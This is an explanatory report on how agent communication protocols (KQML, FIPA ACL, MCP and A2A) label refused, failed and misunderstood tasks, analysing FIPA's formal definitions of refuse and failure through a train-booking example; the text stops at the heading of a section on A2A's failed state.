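# Refusal, failure and inability as message types in agent communication protocols

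## Background: how one agent hands work to another and gets an answer

An agent communication protocol is a set of message formats and rules that software agents use to ask one another for information or work. In the simplest exchange, a supervisor agent gives a task to a worker agent, which does it and returns the result. Sometimes no result comes back because the worker agent declines the task, tries and fails, or cannot understand the message. Protocols provide refusal, failure and inability messages for these cases, and the supervisor relies on them to decide whether to wait, ask again or look elsewhere.

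When one part of a program calls a function, the function may crash, but it cannot refuse to start. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2011) attributes the difference between functions and agents to autonomy, meaning that no agent has direct control over what another does. In its example of an online auction, an auctioneer that controlled its bidders could make any of them bid any amount by calling the right method, which would be nothing like a real auction. Even a simple script that bids up to a limit set by its owner counts as autonomous, as much as a program that mines its owner's messages to work out what to buy. So anything one agent hands to another is a request, which the other agent may turn down.

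A program must also be able to read the answer. A person who is told "the finance system wouldn't let me" can usually work out what to do next, and a supervisor built around a language model may manage that too. But the ordinary code around the supervisor, which handles retries, time limits and bills, needs a label from a short fixed list to branch on. Both sides must also interpret the label the same way. Chopra and Singh describe a buyer that treats a seller's offer as a binding commitment when the seller does not, and their dealings may break down even though every message is well formed. The label "failed" could cause the same problem if one team uses it for work that never began and another for work that stopped halfway.

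### One task, six ways for it to go undone

Suppose a supervisor asks a worker agent to book a train under a price limit and to charge the fare to a project account. The task can go undone in at least six ways:

1. The worker agent has no booking tool.
2. It has the tool, but a policy forbids it to make this booking.
3. It cannot parse the request, perhaps because the price limit arrives in a format it does not recognise.
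4. It could book the train, but it lacks permission to charge the project account.
5. It reserves the seat, and then the payment fails.
6. It stops answering, and the supervisor cannot tell how far it got.

All six leave the traveller without a ticket, but they call for different next steps. Another worker agent may well have the booking tool that this one lacks. If the trouble is permission to charge the account, a different worker agent could run into the same wall. And if a seat is already on hold, a second booking might leave the project with two. Giving the work to another worker agent, or back to the same one on changed terms, is reassignment. A supervisor that wants to reassign sensibly has five questions to answer first:

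- Has the worker agent done anything yet? If it has not, the supervisor can send the same request elsewhere without doing the job twice.
- Does the obstacle lie in the worker agent, the task or the circumstances? A missing tool belongs to one worker agent, while a price limit below every fare on sale belongs to the task and will follow it anywhere.
- Is the obstacle temporary? It makes sense to wait for a payment service that is down for ten minutes, and rarely for a policy to change.
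- What would remove it? It could be an approval, a higher limit or a corrected field.
- What work and side effects remain? There may be a seat on hold, a charge that possibly went through, or a list of fares that the next worker agent could reuse.

### Speech acts and performatives

The practice of labelling a message by the kind of act it performs comes from the philosophy of language. John Austin's main insight was that people do things by speaking. In Chopra and Singh's examples, a judge who declares a couple married brings the marriage about, and a soccer umpire who ejects a player ends that player's permission to be on the field, rather than reporting a fact that already held. Austin also argued that a speaker can put any communication into this form by using a suitable verb, called a performative verb. "The shipment will arrive on Wednesday" becomes "I inform you that the shipment will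 arrive on Wednesday", and "send me the goods" becomes "I request that you send me the goods".

Designers of agent languages drew on this to split a message into two parts. The verb became the message type, or performative, and the rest became the content. Take the content "the worker agent books the train". The supervisor sends it with `request` to ask for a booking. The worker agent can send the same content with `agree` to accept the job, `refuse` to decline it, or `inform` to report that it has booked the train. A program can tell these messages apart without parsing the content. Chopra and Singh point out that the split also suits autonomous agents, because an agent may have no control over what a message describes but still has full control over whether to send it. For example, a worker agent that cannot book a train can still reply that it cannot.

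The same authors think a fixed list of message types is a mistake. Languages in this tradition offer about a dozen, but applications need to express many more meanings. For example, a shop that quotes a price commits to selling at that price, whereas a broker that quotes a stock only reports the last trade. Developers fill such gaps by hard-coding private conventions, which prevents anyone from swapping one agent for another, the purpose of having a common language. I would expect this objection to matter less for negative replies than for offers if the reasons for negative replies didn't vary so much. Declining a train booking and declining a bank transfer are much the same act, but the supervisor needs to know the reason, and a short list of types has little room for that.

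### KQML: `error` and `sorry`

Most agent languages of the 1980s belonged to single projects and depended on the internal data structures of those projects' agents. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) was more general. It came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort of DARPA, the US defence research agency, where a working group on the subject formed in 1990. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993) described it in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, a draft dated 15 June 1993. A KQML message is a string in the style of the programming language Lisp, with a label first and then named fields for the sender, the receiver, the content and so on. The draft uses "performative" for the whole message, while later writers mostly use it for the label alone. A sender that expects an answer puts a tag in the `:reply-with` field, and the answer repeats that tag under `:in-reply-to`.

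Each KQML agent appears from the outside to manage a store of statements about its beliefs and goals. Most performatives query or change that store. The performative closest to handing over a task is `achieve`, which asks the receiver to try to make a statement true of the world. The draft's example is setting the torque of a motor.

Finin and colleagues define two negative replies. An agent sends `error` when it cannot understand an earlier message or considers it illegal, and it can add a numeric code and a comment. It sends `sorry` when it understands the message but cannot provide any response, or any further response. An optional comment can describe the situation behind what the draft calls the "refusal". A few pages later, the draft defines `sorry` again without the comment field, which may only be a slip in an unfinished document.

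Labrou and Finin (1997) tightened both definitions in *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*, though their text never became the official one. They list three causes for `error`: bad syntax, wrong values in the message's fields, and a message that breaks the rules of the conversation. `sorry` now means that the earlier message was fully correct but the agent has nothing to offer in response. It also covers an agent that could give more answers and "for whatever reason decides not to". An agent that replies `sorry` has not finished processing the message, so if it was asked to insert a statement into its store, it did not do so. This version drops the code and the comment, and neither reply has any content.

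These replies distinguish very few of the ways the train booking can go wrong. The request that the worker agent cannot parse gets an `error`. The missing tool, the policy, the missing permission and the failed payment would all get a `sorry`, which under the 1997 proposal has no field for the reason. The failed payment raises a further problem. Inserting a statement is a single step, so an agent that stops before the end leaves nothing behind. A booking has at least two steps, so a worker agent can report that the request was "not processed to the end" while it still has a seat on hold.

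KQML also leaves silence ambiguous. Both texts make confirmation after `achieve` optional, so a supervisor may be unable to tell whether a silent worker agent did the job or died. Both also assume that the network delivers every message, but include a note that this assumption is less useful than it may appear unless the agents themselves are reliable.

KQML's coarseness comes partly from its purpose, which was sharing knowledge. If the request is a question, "no more answers" is often all the asker needs. Chopra and Singh complain more broadly that KQML presumed cooperative agents from the same designers. It gave designers little guidance on which performative to use, and too often they settled on one, typically `tell`, and put all the meaning in the content. Agents from different teams then had great difficulty communicating.

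### FIPA ACL

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wanted its Agent Communication Language (ACL) to fix this. FIPA was a non-profit association with 56 members in June 2002, and is now part of the IEEE Computer Society. Its library of message types, FIPA (2002), became a standard in version J on 3 December 2002. The library defines 22 "communicative acts", FIPA's name for performatives. Besides the act, a message has fields for the sender, the receiver, the content, the formal language and vocabulary (the "ontology") of that content, and the conversation pattern the message belongs to.

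Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, gives an example similar to the train booking. A customer's agent sends a hotel's agent a `request` whose content is the action of booking a suite from June to September 2012. The other fields name a hotel vocabulary and the conversation pattern FIPA-Request. Poslad distinguishes the content of a message, here the booking, from its context, which tells the receiver how to interpret the content. The context includes an identifier that links an answer to its request. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent asks another to deliver a box and tags the request `order567`. The other agent replies with an `agree` that has the same tag and a note that the order has low priority.

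Three of the 22 acts deal directly with work that does not get done. The worker agent sends `refuse` to decline the action, `failure` to report that it tried and did not succeed, and `not-understood` to report that it could not understand the message. `not-understood` roughly corresponds to KQML's `error`, while `refuse` and `failure` split the cases that KQML covered with `sorry`. `not-understood` is the only act in the library that FIPA requires compliant agents to implement.

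### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, is based on remote procedure calls, in which one program runs a procedure on another machine. Anthropic released it in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Its messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a small convention for making such calls. The caller sends a JSON object with a method name, parameters and an identifier. The response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error object with a numeric code. The method for using a tool is `tools/call`. The sample request in Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the current revision, calls a tool named `search` with the query "otters". In this report's terms, the application is the supervisor and the tool server is the worker agent.

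That revision is named for its date, 2026-07-28. It is the fifth release of the specification, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which also claims more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. The protocol no longer has sessions, a major change listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so any copy of a server can now handle any request. A server that must remember something between calls returns an explicit handle, and the caller passes it back as an ordinary argument. For the train booking, the handle might be a reservation number, and a supervisor that loses it may be unable to retrieve the booking. Long-running work goes through a separate Tasks extension, which was among the additions in the release candidate that Model Context Protocol (2026) described earlier in the year.

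Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate whole jobs to other agents. Ghumare (2026) gives its history in *A2A v1.0*. Google published the protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. A2A treats the worker agent as opaque, so the supervisor does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. The supervisor gets a public description of the worker's skills, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through.

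Version 1.0 has nine of those states. A task can be submitted or working. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are terminal states, which a task cannot leave. Input-required and auth-required are interrupted states, in which work pauses until the supervisor supplies information or credentials. The ninth, unspecified, is a placeholder. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for tasks defines a failed task as one that "has finished with an error".

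### From typed messages to typed tasks

Over these thirty-odd years the label has moved from the message to the task.

| Language | Version | What the label describes | Labels for work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQML | Draft of June 1993 | A message | `error`, `sorry` |
| FIPA ACL | Standard of December 2002 | A message | `refuse`, `failure`, `not-understood` |
| MCP | 2026-07-28 | The response to a call | An error with a code, or a result marked `isError` |
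| A2A | 1.0, March 2026 | A task | Rejected, failed, canceled; paused for input or credentials |

A FIPA `refuse` message arrives once, so a supervisor that restarts and loses it has to ask the worker agent again. A rejected A2A task is stored as a record that the supervisor can look up, which is useful for long jobs and for supervisors that crash. Ghumare describes three ways to track a task's state. The supervisor can ask for it at intervals, keep a connection open and receive changes as they happen, or register a web address to which the worker agent posts them.

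A performative expresses what the worker agent means by its reply, for instance that it does not intend to book the train. When the reply carries a state instead, the supervisor learns the condition of the job but has to infer the worker agent's intention. Some A2A answers do not even have a state. A worker agent may reply to a simple request with a single message instead of creating a task, and Ghumare warns client developers to treat that message as a complete answer. If the worker agent without a booking tool replies that way, the supervisor receives only an unlabeled sentence about not booking trains.

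## Refusal: declining to do the task

A worker agent may turn down a task because it is unable or unwilling to do it. In the train example, one worker agent cannot book the train because it lacks a booking tool, while another has the tool but will not use it because its policy forbids the booking. Knowing the reason helps a supervisor decide what to do next, since another worker agent may have the missing tool, while a policy restriction may require a changed request or an approved exception.

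FIPA ACL, A2A and MCP do not reliably distinguish an agent that cannot do a task from one that will not. FIPA's formal definition of `refuse` covers only "cannot", although FIPA's explanations extend it to some cases of "will not". A2A puts both under one label, and the response to an MCP tool call has no label for either.

### What a FIPA `refuse` message means

FIPA defines `refuse` as a combination of two simpler acts. The worker agent uses `disconfirm` to deny that the action is feasible. It then uses `inform` to tell the supervisor a reason, that it has not done the action, and that it does not intend to. Only one message crosses the network, and the two acts spell out its meaning. In a shortened notation, FIPA's definition is:

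```
refuse (i, j, a, φ)  ≡  disconfirm (i, j, Feasible (a)) ; inform (i, j, α)

where α  =  φ ∧ ¬Done (a) ∧ ¬I_i Done (a)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `i`, `j` | The sender and the receiver, here the worker agent and the supervisor |
| `a` | The requested action, performed by `i` |
| `φ` | The reason, written as a statement |
| `≡`, `;` | "Means the same as"; "followed by" |
| `∧`, `∨`, `¬` | And, or, not |
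| `Feasible (a)` | Action `a` can take place |
| `Done (a)` | Action `a` has just taken place |
| `I_i p` | `i` intends to bring about `p` |
| `B_i p` | `i` believes `p` |
| `U_i p` | `i` is unsure of `p` but thinks it more likely than not |
| `Bif_j p`, `Uif_j p` | `j` believes, or leans towards, either `p` or its opposite |

Describing agents in terms of belief and intention doesn't commit a developer to any particular design. FIPA allows that the goals and intentions of a simple Java program may be only implicit in its call stack and its programmer's assumptions. A worker agent might "believe" that it cannot book trains only in the sense that its code has taken the branch for a missing tool.

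Each act also has feasibility preconditions, which must hold before an agent can properly perform it, and a rational effect, which is the result the agent wants. For `refuse` they are:

```
Preconditions:   B_i ¬Feasible (a)
               ∧ B_i (B_j Feasible (a) ∨ U_j Feasible (a))
               ∧ B_i α
               ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j α ∨ Uif_j α)

Effect:          B_j ¬Feasible (a) ∧ B_j α
```

The most important condition, in the top line, is that the worker agent must believe the action is not feasible. It must also believe that the supervisor thinks the action is feasible, or probably is, because `disconfirm` is for correcting someone. Taken literally, this rules out refusing a supervisor that the worker agent knows has no opinion, such as one that sent the request only to find out whether a booking was possible. The remaining lines concern `α`, which combines the reason with the statements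 that the action is not done and not intended. The worker agent must believe all of `α` and must not think that the supervisor already has a view on it.

If the message has its intended effect, the supervisor comes to believe that the action is not feasible and that `α` is true. But FIPA doesn't guarantee this effect, since the receiver may not trust the sender.

The formula describes the action as performed by `i`, so the supervisor can't infer from one worker agent's refusal whether another could book the train. The denial of intention also adds information beyond the denial of feasibility. Under a rule in Annex A, the formal appendix to FIPA's library, an agent that intends an action either believes it is feasible or intends to come to believe that it is. A worker agent could therefore believe that it cannot book the train now and still be working on it, perhaps by moving money into the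 account. Because a `refuse` message also denies the intention, the supervisor knows not to wait for the agent to do this.

In FIPA's example, one agent asks another to reserve a ticket from London Heathrow to Munich for 27 September 1997. The content of the refusal pairs the action, `(reserve-ticket LHR MUC 27-sept-97)`, with the reason, `(insufficient-funds ac12345)`, where the account belongs to the requesting agent. That agent may conclude that it has no ticket and that the other agent considers itself unable to reserve one and does not plan to try. From the reason, it can also infer that a different booking agent charging the same account would probably fail too.

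### Can an unwilling agent send `refuse`?

Suppose a worker agent has a booking tool, a seat within the price limit and permission to charge the account. It turns the job down because its operator wants to keep its capacity for other customers. Under the formal definition, it seems that this worker agent cannot honestly send `refuse`:

1. To refuse an action is, by definition, to disconfirm that the action is feasible and then to inform the receiver of the rest.
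2. An agent may disconfirm a statement only if it believes the statement to be false.
3. An agent that knows it is able to do an action believes that the action is feasible.
4. An agent does not believe both a statement and its opposite.
5. So an agent that knows it is able, but is unwilling, cannot sincerely send `refuse`.

The first two premises come directly from the definitions of `refuse` and `disconfirm`. FIPA concedes in a footnote that an agent might want to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, but its specification does not cover such cases. The fourth premise comes from KD45, a standard logic that FIPA uses for belief. The remaining premise links ability to feasibility, and whether it holds depends on what "feasible" means.

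Annex A entitles an agent that observes an act to believe that the act's lasting preconditions hold. A supervisor that receives `refuse` may therefore conclude that the worker agent believes it can't book trains, and remove it from the list of agents that can, even though the worker might have agreed for a higher fee.

FIPA's library has no ready-made alternative to `refuse` for a worker agent that is unwilling to do a task. An agent sends `agree` to tell the receiver that it intends to do an action, possibly once some condition holds. The exact opposite would state that the sender does not intend to do the action, without commenting on feasibility. The library has a similar message, `reject-proposal`, for an agent that has asked for offers. That agent uses it to tell a bidder that it doesn't want the bidder to perform the offered action, which leaves open whether the bidder could have performed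 it. An unwilling worker would have to send a plain `inform` stating that it does not intend to do the action. That would be accurate, but a supervisor whose code checks for `refuse` would miss it.

### What "feasible" covers

Annex A defines `Feasible (a, p)` to mean that `a` can take place and that, if it does, `p` will be true just afterwards. The shorter `Feasible (a)` sets `p` to "true", which leaves only the condition that `a` can take place. FIPA doesn't define "can" any further. In the ordinary sense of the word, a worker agent that has the tool and the money can book the train if a seat is available, whatever its operator wants, so the argument holds.

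In the looser main text, an agent refuses when it cannot meet all the preconditions for the action, "both implicit and explicit". One of FIPA's two examples is a request for an action for which "it" has insufficient privilege, where "it" most naturally means the requesting agent. The agent that receives such a request may be able to carry it out, but the requester lacks the right to ask. If authorisation counts as a precondition, the action is infeasible without it and the refusal is sincere. Annex A gives this reading some support, because in one of its sample formulas an action is feasible exactly when its precondition holds. But the formula is there to explain notation, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

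FIPA lists no preconditions for booking a train, so the designers of the booking agents decide what they are. If a designer counts "the travel policy allows it" as a precondition, a booking that the policy forbids is infeasible, and the worker agent can refuse it on those grounds.

This solution fails for another of FIPA's cases, in which one agent asks another whether a statement is true. FIPA tells the second agent to send `refuse` if it has no knowledge of the matter or "will not permit" the first agent to know. Here the library does list the preconditions for answering. The second agent must believe either the statement or its opposite, and must not think that the first agent already has a view. An agent that knows the answer and keeps it secret can satisfy both conditions, yet FIPA instructs it to send a message denying that answering is feasible. FIPA opens the passage by noting that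 answering "may not be possible", so it apparently counted unwillingness to disclose as a kind of impossibility.

FIPA's formulas treat willingness and feasibility separately. This is a reason not to resolve the conflict by making willingness an implicit precondition of every action, which would make any unwilling agent an unable one. An agent that sends `refuse` denies that the action is feasible and then denies that it intends to do it. The formula for `failure` requires that the action was feasible and that the agent intended it. There would be little point in stating both if feasibility already included intention. Annex A also treats reluctance separately. When an agent picks an act to reach a goal, one condition is that it has no reason for not doing the act, and FIPA doesn't list this condition among the act's feasibility preconditions.

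So the formal definition supports "cannot", while the explanations include at least one clear "will not". FIPA gives no rule for choosing between them. It labels Annex A informative in the title but normative in the opening paragraph, where it also claims that the annex adds nothing to the main text. FIPA also admits that it has no way to test whether an agent conforms to the formal model, so a developer who uses `refuse` for unwillingness is unlikely to be caught. A supervisor does best to read `refuse` as "this worker agent is not going to do it" and to check the reason for evidence of whether it could.

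### Smith and Cohen: refusal as a lack of commitment

Six years before FIPA's library became a standard, Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* defined refusal without mentioning ability. It treats communication as a way for agents to build, maintain and disband teams. A request is an attempt to form a team with the agent that receives it. By asking, the requester already commits itself to the goal of having the other agent do the task. If the requester finds that the task is done, has become impossible or no longer matters, it will try to make sure that both agents know. Smith and Cohen call this commitment a persistent weak achievement goal (PWAG).

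The request fully achieves its goal only if the other agent does the task because of a matching commitment, so doing the task by accident does not fulfill the request.

With some of the bookkeeping removed, their definition of refusal is:

```
REFUSE (y, x, a)  =  ASSERT (y, x, □¬ PWAG (y, x, DONE (y, a), ψ))
```

Here `y` is the worker agent, `x` is the supervisor, `a` is the task, `□` means "always", and `ψ` is the commitment the supervisor made by asking. The worker agent asserts that it will never commit to doing `a` in response to `ψ`.

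In Smith and Cohen's account, an agent that refuses denies that it is willing to do the task. They write that an agent may refuse "for any reason, such as a prior conflicting goal". The worker agent that is saving its capacity can send this refusal sincerely, even though FIPA's formula excludes that case. A worker with no booking tool could also send it, if it knows that it will never take the job. The supervisor then learns that this worker won't do the job, but not why. Both theories assume that agents are sincere, but they differ in what an agent asserts when it refuses.

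Smith and Cohen also prove that after a request and a refusal, the supervisor no longer has a persistent goal that this agent do the task, because the refusal has made that goal unreachable. If the supervisor has a separate goal that the task be done by anyone, they expect it to pursue that goal by other means, which for the train booking means reassigning it. FIPA's definition goes only as far as what the supervisor believes, and leaves the supervisor to plan what to do next.

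Smith and Cohen apply the theory to a well-known diagram by Winograd and Flores, which maps the moves that can follow a request. In the diagram, an immediate refusal leads straight to an end point. Neither agent has to withdraw, because the refusing agent never took on an obligation and the refusal releases the requester from its obligation. Smith and Cohen count the dialogue as successfully concluded even though the task has not been done.

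Smith and Cohen's definition of refusal doesn't cover an agent that is only temporarily unavailable, because the agent must assert that it will never commit to the task. A worker agent that is busy until this evening cannot sincerely say that about a booking. The definition works better when an agent objects to the terms of a request. Smith and Cohen define a counteroffer as a refusal followed by an assertion that the agent would commit if it received a slightly different request. For example, a worker agent whose policy forbids first-class travel could refuse a first-class booking and add that it would book second class. The supervisor would then know how to change the request and could send it back to the same agent.

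### A2A's rejected state

A2A has one label, "rejected", for both kinds of refusal. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0, describes a rejected task as one that the agent "has decided to not perform". The agent may decide this when it creates the task, or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". A task's status must include a state, but a message explaining the state is optional, so a worker agent can reject the train booking without revealing whether it lacked a tool or followed a policy.

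An agent that receives FIPA's `refuse` can conclude that the action has not been done. A rejection in A2A is weaker evidence of this, because it can come after work has begun. A worker agent may spend an hour on a booking before rejecting it, and by then it may have put a seat on hold or stored a list of fares with the task. The supervisor should check the task record before sending the booking elsewhere, though even a clean record doesn't prove that no seat is on hold.

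Using "rejected" for tasks an agent can't do also makes it overlap with "failed". If the worker agent starts work and finds that no seats are left, it could justify either label.

How soon the supervisor learns of a rejection depends on how it sent the task. By default, the call waits until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state, so an immediate rejection comes back as the reply. If the supervisor asked the call to return at once, the returned task may still be in progress, and the supervisor has to check it later by fetching it by its identifier or listing all its tasks in the rejected state. It can't subscribe to updates after the rejection, because the server answers a subscription to any task in a terminal state with an `UnsupportedOperationError`. That error applies only to the subscription, so a supervisor that treats it as the answer to the booking will miss the refusal.

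Some refusals are never recorded as rejected tasks. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in version 0.2.1, makes the worker agent responsible for authorisation, which it may base on the skill requested, the action attempted or its data policies. For authentication problems, the specification recommends standard HTTP status codes such as 401 and 403, which reach the supervisor outside the task record. FIPA's case of insufficient privilege could be handled this way if the requester has not properly identified itself. If another credential would help mid-task, the worker agent can instead pause the task in the auth-required state.

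### When A2A gained the rejected state

The sources disagree about when this state was added. In the second part of the guide to version 1.0, Ghumare includes a table of changes for readers who learned the protocol in 2025. It lists `rejected`, `auth-required` and `unspecified` as new in 1.0. But Google's version 0.2.1 already has `rejected` as a terminal state and `auth-required` as a pause. Ghumare's table dates the later version 0.3 to July 2025, so these two states must predate 1.0. Version 1.0 did change their spelling, for example from `rejected` to `TASK_STATE_REJECTED`, which may be why the table lists them as new.

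A2A's rejected state may have been added after the protocol launched in April 2025. An undated teaching page from VIPS lists only six standard states: submitted, working, input-required, completed, failed and canceled. This is weak evidence, because the list could date from the launch or be a shortened version of a later one. The safest conclusion is that A2A had a rejected state by July 2025.

Neither the entry in Google's specification nor Ghumare's table explains the addition. One plausible reason is that none of the six states on the list fits a refusal well. A worker agent that declined a booking would have to report it as failed, though it had attempted nothing, or as canceled, though the supervisor had not canceled it.

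The boundary between rejected and canceled tasks was still unclear in version 0.2.1 of A2A. Google gives "server-side policy" as one possible cause of a canceled task, and describes a rejected task only as one that ended because the remote agent rejected it. A third-party Rust library, documented on docs.rs, instead reserves canceled for tasks that the caller called off, and gives a policy violation as its example of a rejected task. A developer who learned A2A from that library might assume that every rejection means the worker agent will not do the task, and overlook the possibility that it lacked a tool.

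A refusal can also become unrecognizable before it reaches the supervisor. The Rust library has an extra state, `unknown`, for values it cannot interpret, such as those from a future version of the protocol. Suppose a client expects the older spelling `rejected`, receives `TASK_STATE_REJECTED`, and files it under `unknown`. In version 0.2.1, `unknown` also covers invalid and expired task identifiers, so the supervisor could not tell the refusal from a lost record.

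Such mixtures of versions are likely for a while. According to Ghumare, the official JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze. The official kits include a compatibility mode for version 0.3, which should prevent the problem where developers use it. A supervisor with hand-written parsing code should at least raise an alarm when it receives a state it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, the traveller could be left waiting for a booking that nobody is making.

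### MCP has no label for refusal

None of the responses that MCP allows for a tool call means "I decline". A tool server that declines a booking has to borrow one of them:

- An error with a code makes the refusal look like a problem with the call.
- A result marked `isError` puts it in the same class as a tool that ran and crashed.
- An unmarked result with an apology in the text looks like success to any code that checks only the mark.

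The lack of a refusal label is understandable in a protocol based on remote procedure calls, since a procedure cannot refuse a request. But a tool server may well enforce its operator's policy on who can book what, and then it needs to refuse requests as much as any agent does. Code that branches on labels will miss these refusals unless the developers of the server and the supervisor have agreed on a private convention.

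### Two refused bookings compared

| | No booking tool | A policy forbids the booking |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA ACL | `refuse` | `refuse` if the designer counts the policy as a precondition; otherwise an `inform` that the worker agent does not intend to book |
| Smith and Cohen | A refusal | A refusal, or a counteroffer if the policy would allow a different booking |
| A2A 1.0 | Rejected | Rejected |
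| MCP | An error with a code, or a result marked `isError` | An error with a code, or a result marked `isError` |

The missing tool is the easy case for FIPA. The worker agent believes that it cannot book the train, the supervisor presumably thought that it could, and `refuse` corrects the mistake. The supervisor then knows that this agent has not booked a ticket, and it can look for another agent with the tool. The supervisor can do the same after a rejected A2A task, provided that the worker agent rejected it at the outset or explained why.

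Better advance information would prevent some of these refusals. A2A worker agents publish a list of skills, which Google Cloud describes as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". But Ghumare points out that a skill consists of names, tags and examples with no agreed meaning. The supervisor still needs a language model or its own routing table to match a task to a worker agent. A supervisor that sees the skill "travel planning" might reasonably send a booking to an agent that only looks up timetables, and discover the mistake when the agent rejects the task.

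The forbidden booking is harder to handle because the supervisor learns so little from the label. Under FIPA, two worker agents with the same tool and the same policy could send different messages, depending on what their designers counted as a precondition. Under A2A, both would probably report rejected, as would an agent with no tool. The supervisor then has to find out whose policy forbade the booking. If it was the policy of the worker agent's operator, a competitor's agent may accept the job. If it was the policy of the traveller's employer, every worker agent that enforces the employer's rules should refuse, and without an explanation the supervisor may have to ask several of them before it suspects that the rule is the employer's.

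## Failure: attempting the task and not completing it

Suppose the worker agent accepts the train booking and puts a seat on hold, but the payment then fails. The agent has already begun the work, so it can no longer refuse the job and has to report a failure.

FIPA ACL, A2A and MCP each have a label for failure, but they define it differently. A FIPA agent sends `failure` when it has tried to perform an action and failed. An A2A task is marked as failed if it ended with an error. In the current revision of MCP, a task is marked as failed only if the call itself failed, so a task in which a booking tool reports a declined card is still marked as completed.

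### FIPA's formula for `failure`

A `refuse` message combines two simpler acts, but `failure` is a single `inform` with a long content. In the notation used earlier for `refuse`, FIPA defines it as:

```
failure (i, j, a, φ)  ≡  inform (i, j, α)

where α  =  (∃e) Single (e) ∧ Done (e, Feasible (a) ∧ I_i Done (a))
            ∧ φ ∧ ¬Done (a) ∧ ¬I_i Done (a)
```

Here `i` is the worker agent, `j` is the supervisor and `a` is the booking. The content has these parts:

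| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(∃e) Single (e) ∧ Done (e, …)` | Some event `e`, which is one action and not a sequence, has just taken place, and the conditions in the brackets held just before it |
| `Feasible (a)`, in the brackets | At that time, the booking could take place |
| `I_i Done (a)`, in the brackets | At that time, the worker agent intended to make the booking |
| `φ` | The statement given as the reason is true |
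| `¬Done (a)` | The booking has not been made |
| `¬I_i Done (a)` | The worker agent no longer intends to make it |

The preconditions for `α` are the same as in `refuse`.

The last three parts also appear in the definition of `refuse`. From either message, the supervisor learns that the booking has not been made, that this worker agent does not intend to make it, and that some reason is true. But an agent that refuses says that the booking is not feasible now, while an agent that reports a failure says that it was feasible earlier.

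The formula doesn't require the reason to have caused the failure. FIPA acknowledges this and leaves the causal link informally implied. A worker agent could therefore give "it is raining in Munich" as its reason and satisfy the formula if it was raining. It can also give the constant `true`, which amounts to giving no reason.

### What a supervisor can conclude

A supervisor that receives `failure` shouldn't wait for another attempt. An agent that plans to retry the payment in ten minutes still intends to make the booking, so it cannot sincerely send `failure` yet. Once it does, the supervisor can give the booking to another agent with little risk that the first will later book a second ticket. The first agent might still accept a new request, since it has only dropped its earlier intention.

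The supervisor does not learn whether a new attempt would work. FIPA entitles it to believe that the action is feasible or was feasible "at the time the agent attempted to perform the action", so the action may not be feasible now. The payment service might be back in a minute, or the bank might have blocked the card. FIPA comments that there is often little either agent can do to take the attempt further.

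The supervisor also can't conclude that nothing has happened, because `¬Done (a)` means only that the whole action did not take place. If the action is "book the train and charge the project account", the formula is true while the seat is on hold, and would also be true if the worker agent had never contacted the railway.

Some worker agents will not know whether they succeeded. For example, the connection may drop after the agent sends the charge to the bank but before the bank responds. The agent then believes neither that the booking was made nor that it wasn't, so it can't sincerely report success or send `failure`. It would have to send an ordinary `inform` about the state of the payment, and code that checks only for `failure` would miss it. In practice, a developer would probably have the agent send `failure` anyway, and a supervisor that trusted it and booked again could pay twice.

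Read literally, the formula also covers cases where nobody attempted anything. FIPA explains `e` as the attempt, but the formula requires only that `e` has just happened. The worker agent need not have performed `e`, and `e` need not have anything to do with trains. Suppose a worker agent agrees to make the booking at noon, but drops it at eleven when a better-paying customer asks for its time. Before the customer's request, the booking was feasible and the agent intended to make it. Now the booking has not been made and the agent no longer intends to make it. Every part of the formula is true, with the customer's request as `e`.

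An able but unwilling agent can't sincerely send `refuse`. Oddly, if it first agrees to a task and then changes its mind, the formula for `failure` lets it report that. FIPA's plain-language summary doesn't allow this, because it describes `failure` as a report of an attempt. Developers should follow the summary, but a supervisor can't be sure that they all have.

### Was the missing file ever feasible to open?

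FIPA illustrates `failure` with an agent that has failed to open a file. The action is `(open "foo.txt")` and the reason is `(error-message "No such file: foo.txt")`. The example seems to conflict with the formula because, if the file was missing all along, opening it was never feasible and the agent's message is false.

The example could still be correct if the file existed when the agent set out to open it but disappeared before the agent could do so. This can happen on a busy computer, but the error message doesn't indicate it, and FIPA surely didn't mean the example to depend on that happening.

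Another way is to loosen "feasible" to cover anything the agent is generally equipped to do. Opening `foo.txt` would then be feasible for any agent that can open files, even if the file doesn't exist. But FIPA's ticket example for `refuse` suggests a stricter reading. If an empty account makes a reservation infeasible for an agent equipped to reserve tickets, a missing file should make opening it infeasible too.

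The best repair is probably to require only that the agent believed the action was feasible. FIPA's description of `failure` supports this, because it refers to an act that the sender "considered feasible". The bracketed condition would then be `B_i Feasible (a)`, and the agent could truthfully report that it expected to open the file and was wrong. The change would add little to the formula, because FIPA already ties intending an action to believing that it is feasible.

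The repaired definition would let the supervisor conclude only that the worker agent had thought the action was feasible, whereas FIPA's definition lets it conclude that the action really was. The weaker conclusion is safer, because a supervisor that believed opening `foo.txt` had been possible a moment ago might pass the file to one agent after another.

On this reading, an obstacle present from the start can lead to either message, depending on when the worker agent discovers it. For example, an agent that checks the account balance before doing anything else finds too little money and sends `refuse`, while an agent that reserves the seat before trying to charge the same account sends `failure`. The supervisor should expect either message for an underfunded account. If it keeps statistics on which agents fail most often, the agent that reserves first will seem unreliable, and the one that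 checks first will seem unwilling to do the task.

### A2A's failed state

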